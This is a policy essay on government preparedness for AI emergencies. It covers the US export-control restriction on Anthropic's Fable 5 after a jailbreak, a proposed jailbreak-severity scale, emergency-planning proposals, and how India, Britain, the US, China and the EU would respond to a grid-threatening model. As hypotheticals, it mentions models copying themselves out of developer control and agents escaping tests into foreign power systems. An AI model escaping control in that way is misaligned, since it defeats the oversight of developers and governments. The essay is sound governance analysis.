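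The government does not appear to have published its evaluation, so outsiders can't tell whether officials knew of something worse than Amazon's finding. Officials had less than a day between Amazon's call and the letter, which is very little time to test a new claim about a model. However, they may have relied on earlier tests, because the government had helped examine Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

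### Who decided, and under which law

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. Kessler said that no other departments had formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. The departments of State, Defense and Energy normally review export licence applications, but they do not have to approve this kind of letter. The government's experts on military networks and power grids therefore had no formal say.

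The export control bureau was also an unexpected choice. As Horizon points out, neither Trump's order of 2 June nor NSPM-11 had given it a task. The order had ruled out using its provisions on frontier models to require a licence, but ten days later the administration required one under a different law.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The Commerce Department sends such letters fairly regularly to stop American companies from selling chip equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic. The law firm Mayer Brown calls the step unprecedented in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

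The legal basis for the restriction is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Lutnick cited a rule on military intelligence uses in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied the restriction to all foreigners. It is also unclear whether answering a question counts as exporting a model, since the user never receives the model. The department could reply that a foreign company can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. The essay argues that this reply is weak because the same regulations do not treat a merely possible transfer of technology as a release. A lawsuit filed on 23 June makes a similar argument.

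In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress from both parties also asked Lutnick what the technical evidence was, whether unrestricted models could do the same things, and who would decide when to restore access. Their last question means that six days after the order, even the lawmakers who follow AI most closely did not know who was in charge of it.

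### How the controls ended

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to the company, the Commerce Department's testing institute examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to some models, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks and computing power for tests.

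CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" is surprising because the government's framework is voluntary. That month OpenAI also delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau could restrict their models if they did not follow the process in the June order.

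The episode shows that the United States can take a closed model offline within about a day if an American company runs it. That would be very valuable against a truly dangerous model. But the method was crude because Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including partners who were using Mythos 5 to defend important software. Reversing the decision took 18 days, although according to Anthropic's evidence the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new.

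Anthropic does not object to the power as such. It thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It has also begun to draft a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. They would score each jailbreak on four questions:

- How far beyond existing tools does it take the attacker?
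- For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can other people find or obtain it?

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would have scored very low on the first question, and officials could have asked for a fix before ordering a shutdown. But the companies would be writing the scale governments use to judge their products, so a public testing body should at least check the scores. The scale also covers only ways to get around a model's safeguards, so it would not help an official decide what to do about an agent that breaks out of a test.

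### What other fields have settled in advance

Public health has the best-known deadlines. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a country has 48 hours to assess reports of an urgent event, and 24 hours after that to notify the organisation if the event may be an international emergency. Officials ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to limits on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, they must notify the organisation. Because the rule requires them to do this, a false alarm is much less of a personal risk.

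AI would need different questions, because an outbreak already has patients, while a test of a dangerous model may not have harmed anyone. A health ministry can send its own doctors to a hospital, but only the developer may be able to see what its agents did. A total limit of 72 hours would be too long for a software flaw, which attackers can exploit within minutes of learning about it. A government would also not know whom to notify, because no international body receives warnings about AI in this way.

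Nuclear regulators share the International Atomic Energy Agency's event scale, which runs from 0 to 7, so an official in Brazil knows roughly how bad a level 5 accident in Japan is without reading the engineers' report. However, the scale is meant for communication and does not specify what anyone should do. Early ratings can also mislead people. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident at level 4 and raised it to level 7 a month later.

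A similar scale for AI would be harder to design. A nuclear accident happens at a known plant, and its severity depends largely on how much radiation escapes. Mengesha gives examples of AI incidents without such clear boundaries, including a cyberattack that disables a biological laboratory's safety systems, and a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but cannot improve itself. The copied model might be harmless or the start of a disaster, so nobody would know how to rate the incident.

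The US government assigns lead agencies to infrastructure sectors, including the Energy Department for electricity, the Treasury for finance and the Environmental Protection Agency for water. Each agency knows the owners in its sector and has regular ways of sharing information with them, which helps explain why the Treasury could warn the banks about Mythos so quickly. But these agencies deal with the possible victims. If one model threatens all three sectors, each agency can lead the response in its own sector and still leave nobody in charge of talks with the model's developer.

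All three systems also developed over decades, mostly after accidents. Mengesha argues that governments can't rely on learning about AI this way, because the harm could be greater and the time to respond shorter.

### Two proposals for planning ahead

Mengesha, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, proposes a public register of emergency plans, which he calls a Scenario Response Registry. It would work in four steps:

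1. An independent panel writes scenarios, such as a model that escapes to rented computers.
2. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file a plan. It states what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
3. A public authority compares the plans and looks for gaps and contradictions.
4. Drills and real incidents lead to better scenarios.

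The third step is the most useful. Suppose a cloud company plans to cut off an escaped model when the police ask, while the police assume the company will already have done so. Each plan looks sensible alone, but together they leave the model running. The register would show this mismatch before a model escaped.

Companies might file impressive plans and then ignore them. Mengesha therefore suggests rewarding good plans, for example with access to public computing power, and requiring a financial bond that a company loses if it doesn't act when the trigger in its own plan is met. Someone would have to judge whether the trigger had been met, which would reopen the original dispute about evidence. He calls the proposal tentative, and nobody appears to have tried it.

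Mengesha and colleagues ask which abilities would help a government in many different crises, covering loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Preparing for the most likely crisis had left Britain poorly prepared for a slightly different one. Its planners ranked influenza as the top risk from 2008 to 2020, but their plans did not allow for people spreading Covid-19 without symptoms.

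The team listed 65 such abilities, each consisting of an action and a target, such as containing a model already in use. For each scenario, they asked whether each ability would be relevant, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. They then scored how much it would help and how much harm it might do.

Only 13 of the 65 have been rated so far. Coordination ranked near the top under most strategies. Containing a model was useful less often but more often decisive. Twelve of the 13 would usually require governments to prepare before the crisis. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 at once, so a government with 11 might still fail.

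This is weak evidence, because members of the research team made the ratings and no ability had more than two raters. The team also treats its results as tentative. Its main advice is that governments should name a lead body for each kind of crisis and check beforehand that officials know the right people at AI companies and in allied governments. This would be worth doing even if the ratings were wrong, because it would take few resources. The team cites a Chatham House study which found that governments built such networks during the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack and Covid-19, when it would have been better to have them already.

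They also argue that more specialised plans are not enough, because each examines one class of threat in depth and leaves out the rest. Two examples are *Preparing for AI Security Incidents*, published in September 2025 by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND's plan for responding to a loss of control. A government could use both, but it would still have to find out which staff and powers the plans have in common.

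### Where Britain's planning stops

Britain's official risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any event less likely than 1 in 100,000. It also treats AI as a chronic problem, like a slow decline in public trust, rather than a possible sudden emergency. A model that could disable a power grid might therefore get little attention until it existed.

The government tests its general ability to respond to crises. In 2026, the Cabinet Office's National Capabilities Assessment covered 23 areas, and for the first time a separate team tried to find weaknesses in it. Mengesha and colleagues consider this Britain's only current way of preparing for a sudden AI emergency. But the assessment has no set of AI scenarios, so it can't show whether ministers would know how to respond to a warning from AISI. The government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, from June 2026, describes possible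 futures but not what each department would need to do in them.

The researchers found no body responsible for working out what all the departments together would need in an AI emergency. The Cabinet Office seems the natural choice, because it already runs the assessment, and AISI could write the technical scenarios. Finding gaps in planning through an exercise based on one of these scenarios would cost much less than finding them during a real blackout.

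### China's four phases

China has put AI into its general emergency system. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe how the national emergency plan of February 2025 placed AI security incidents on the same list as earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides every emergency into four phases:

1. prevention and preparedness;
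2. monitoring and early warning;
3. response and rescue;
4. recovery and reconstruction.

In September 2025, a Chinese national standards committee published guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. They recommend that companies automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs, and assess how well they responded after an emergency. Chinese developers that follow the guidelines share a severity scale with the rest of their industry, which most Western developers do not.

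However, Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing rules mostly cover harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophic risks is still underdeveloped. The best thresholds for those risks come from a voluntary framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing. When a model approaches a "yellow line", the developer should add protection and oversight. Crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on further development or release. Tying each line to a response in this way would have helped in the June case. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators require developers to test for catastrophic risks and adopt policies of this kind.

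Chinese officials can press a company hard without a new law, but they must first recognise the danger. In a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society and Simon Hedlin, who studies AI policy, write that oversight is scattered among the internet regulator, the economic planning commission and several ministries. Some agencies lack technical staff, while many of the best experts work in institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models. Expertise and authority are therefore split in China much as they are in Britain, though the Chinese government has more power.

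The internet regulator and the planning commission have sent officials to AI companies to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. Such talks may work well while there are only a few such companies. Limits matter most for open-weight models, which Chinese developers often rely on, because nobody can recall these models once they are released. Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai are preparing a scheme that would rate models before release as green for full publication, yellow for gradual release or red for a pause until a review is complete.

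### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and to hold a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the Americans write "SI" and the Chinese "AI". The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and Beijing "in November". Neither announcement, as quoted, defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one.

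The channel would be most useful in preventing a misunderstanding. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and entered the computers of a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the American armed forces. American officials could phone within the hour to explain the mistake and help stop the agent. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The same people might need both lines.

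In a speech in New York in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China had begun the dialogue and were setting up a direct line for prompt warnings about serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to share good practice in testing models before release.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. China's state news agency reported more generally that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither article mentions the incident channel. It was unclear in early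 December whether the channel was working, or whether officials had held a separate session of the dialogue.

Lee and Hedlin argue that each government needs information to report as well as a working line. Without a federal reporting duty on developers, Washington might learn from Beijing that an agent had escaped. Each government would also hesitate to admit that one of its leading companies had lost control of a model, since this could reveal what the model can do. The two governments might start with incidents that both want to stop, such as an agent that no company in either country recognises as its own.

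### One warning in four places

To see how these arrangements might work, suppose that testers find on a Friday evening that a new model can take over a control program used by power companies in India, Britain, the United States and the EU. In a simulation, the model switched off substations in eight of ten attempts. An American developer runs the model on its own servers and sells access worldwide. The maker of the control program needs three weeks to write a fix. Until then, power companies can disconnect the program from the internet and send engineers to operate equipment by hand.

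Somebody has to make two decisions: whether to tell the power companies to disconnect, and whether to make the developer restrict the model.

| | India | UK | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who assesses the finding** | CERT-In and the centre for critical infrastructure; later, the AI Safety Institute | AISI for the model, the NCSC for the threat | CAISSI or the NSA for the model, the Energy Department and CISA for the grid | The AI Office, with help from the scientific panel |
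| **Who decides about the grid** | Power ministry and CERT-In | Energy ministers and Ofgem, the energy regulator | The Energy Secretary, if the President declares a grid emergency | National governments and regulators |
| **Who decides about the model** | No named body; probably MeitY | No named body; ministers can ask the developer | No named body; in June, the Commerce Secretary | The Commission |
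| **What power exists** | Directions to companies; probably blocking access to the model within India | Orders to power companies to fix security failings; none to withdraw a model | Emergency orders to power companies; export controls, on a disputed legal basis | National orders to power companies; an EU order to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| **What the standing committee can set in motion** | AIGEG can bring ministries and regulators together | The AI Cabinet Committee can choose a lead department and settle disputes | The Super Intelligence Force can commit its members' departments and go to the President | The scientific panel can send a qualified alert |
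| **Where no deadline applies** | The whole route through TPEC and AIGEG | From AISI's finding to a minister's decision | From the test result to an order about the grid or the model | The panel's vote, and the Commission's final decision |

India could act fastest through CERT-In, which has the legal power to direct companies. AIGEG would be slower because it includes neither the power ministry nor an electricity regulator, so it would first have to find someone who could explain what happens to a city when its power company disconnects the program. India could probably block the model's website, as it blocked TikTok in 2020, but that would not stop an attacker in another country.

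Britain would probably get a good assessment quickly, since AISI and the NCSC already work together. The Cabinet committee could then decide in one meeting which department leads and where scarce engineers go first. But no minister could order the developer to restrict the model. Burnham would have to phone the company or the White House, and the company might reasonably want to see the evidence before switching off a product at short notice.

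American officials have the widest choice of powers but no agreed order in which to use them. Under the Federal Power Act, the Energy Secretary can order emergency measures once the President identifies a grid security emergency, such as the imminent danger of a cyberattack. Someone would have to persuade Trump to identify one, and he has called warnings about AI a hoax. The Commerce Department could restrict the model as it did in June, but foreign nationals would lose access first, including British and Indian engineers who might be using it to find similar flaws in their own grids. The Force could decide who leads, but only if its members met before Monday and invited the Commerce Department.

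The EU has the clearest legal power over the developer, and the Commission can use it without waiting for an alert from the scientific panel, which could take weeks. The grid is a harder problem because electricity flows across Europe's borders, so a blackout in one country can spread to its neighbours, but each government gives orders only to its own power companies. If France disconnected the program on Saturday and Germany waited for more evidence, a blackout in Germany could still spread to France. If the AI Office informed ENISA and the network of national cyber authorities, they could help the governments agree.

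A short emergency power might help in all four places. The law could let one named official order a restriction for 72 hours on fairly weak evidence, then require written reasons and a second assessment before anyone extended it. A false alarm would cost the developer only three days of sales. Under this rule, the Commerce Department would have had to justify its June order by the 15th or let Fable 5 go back online. The second assessment should come from people who did not ask for the first order, or officials would probably renew it without much thought.
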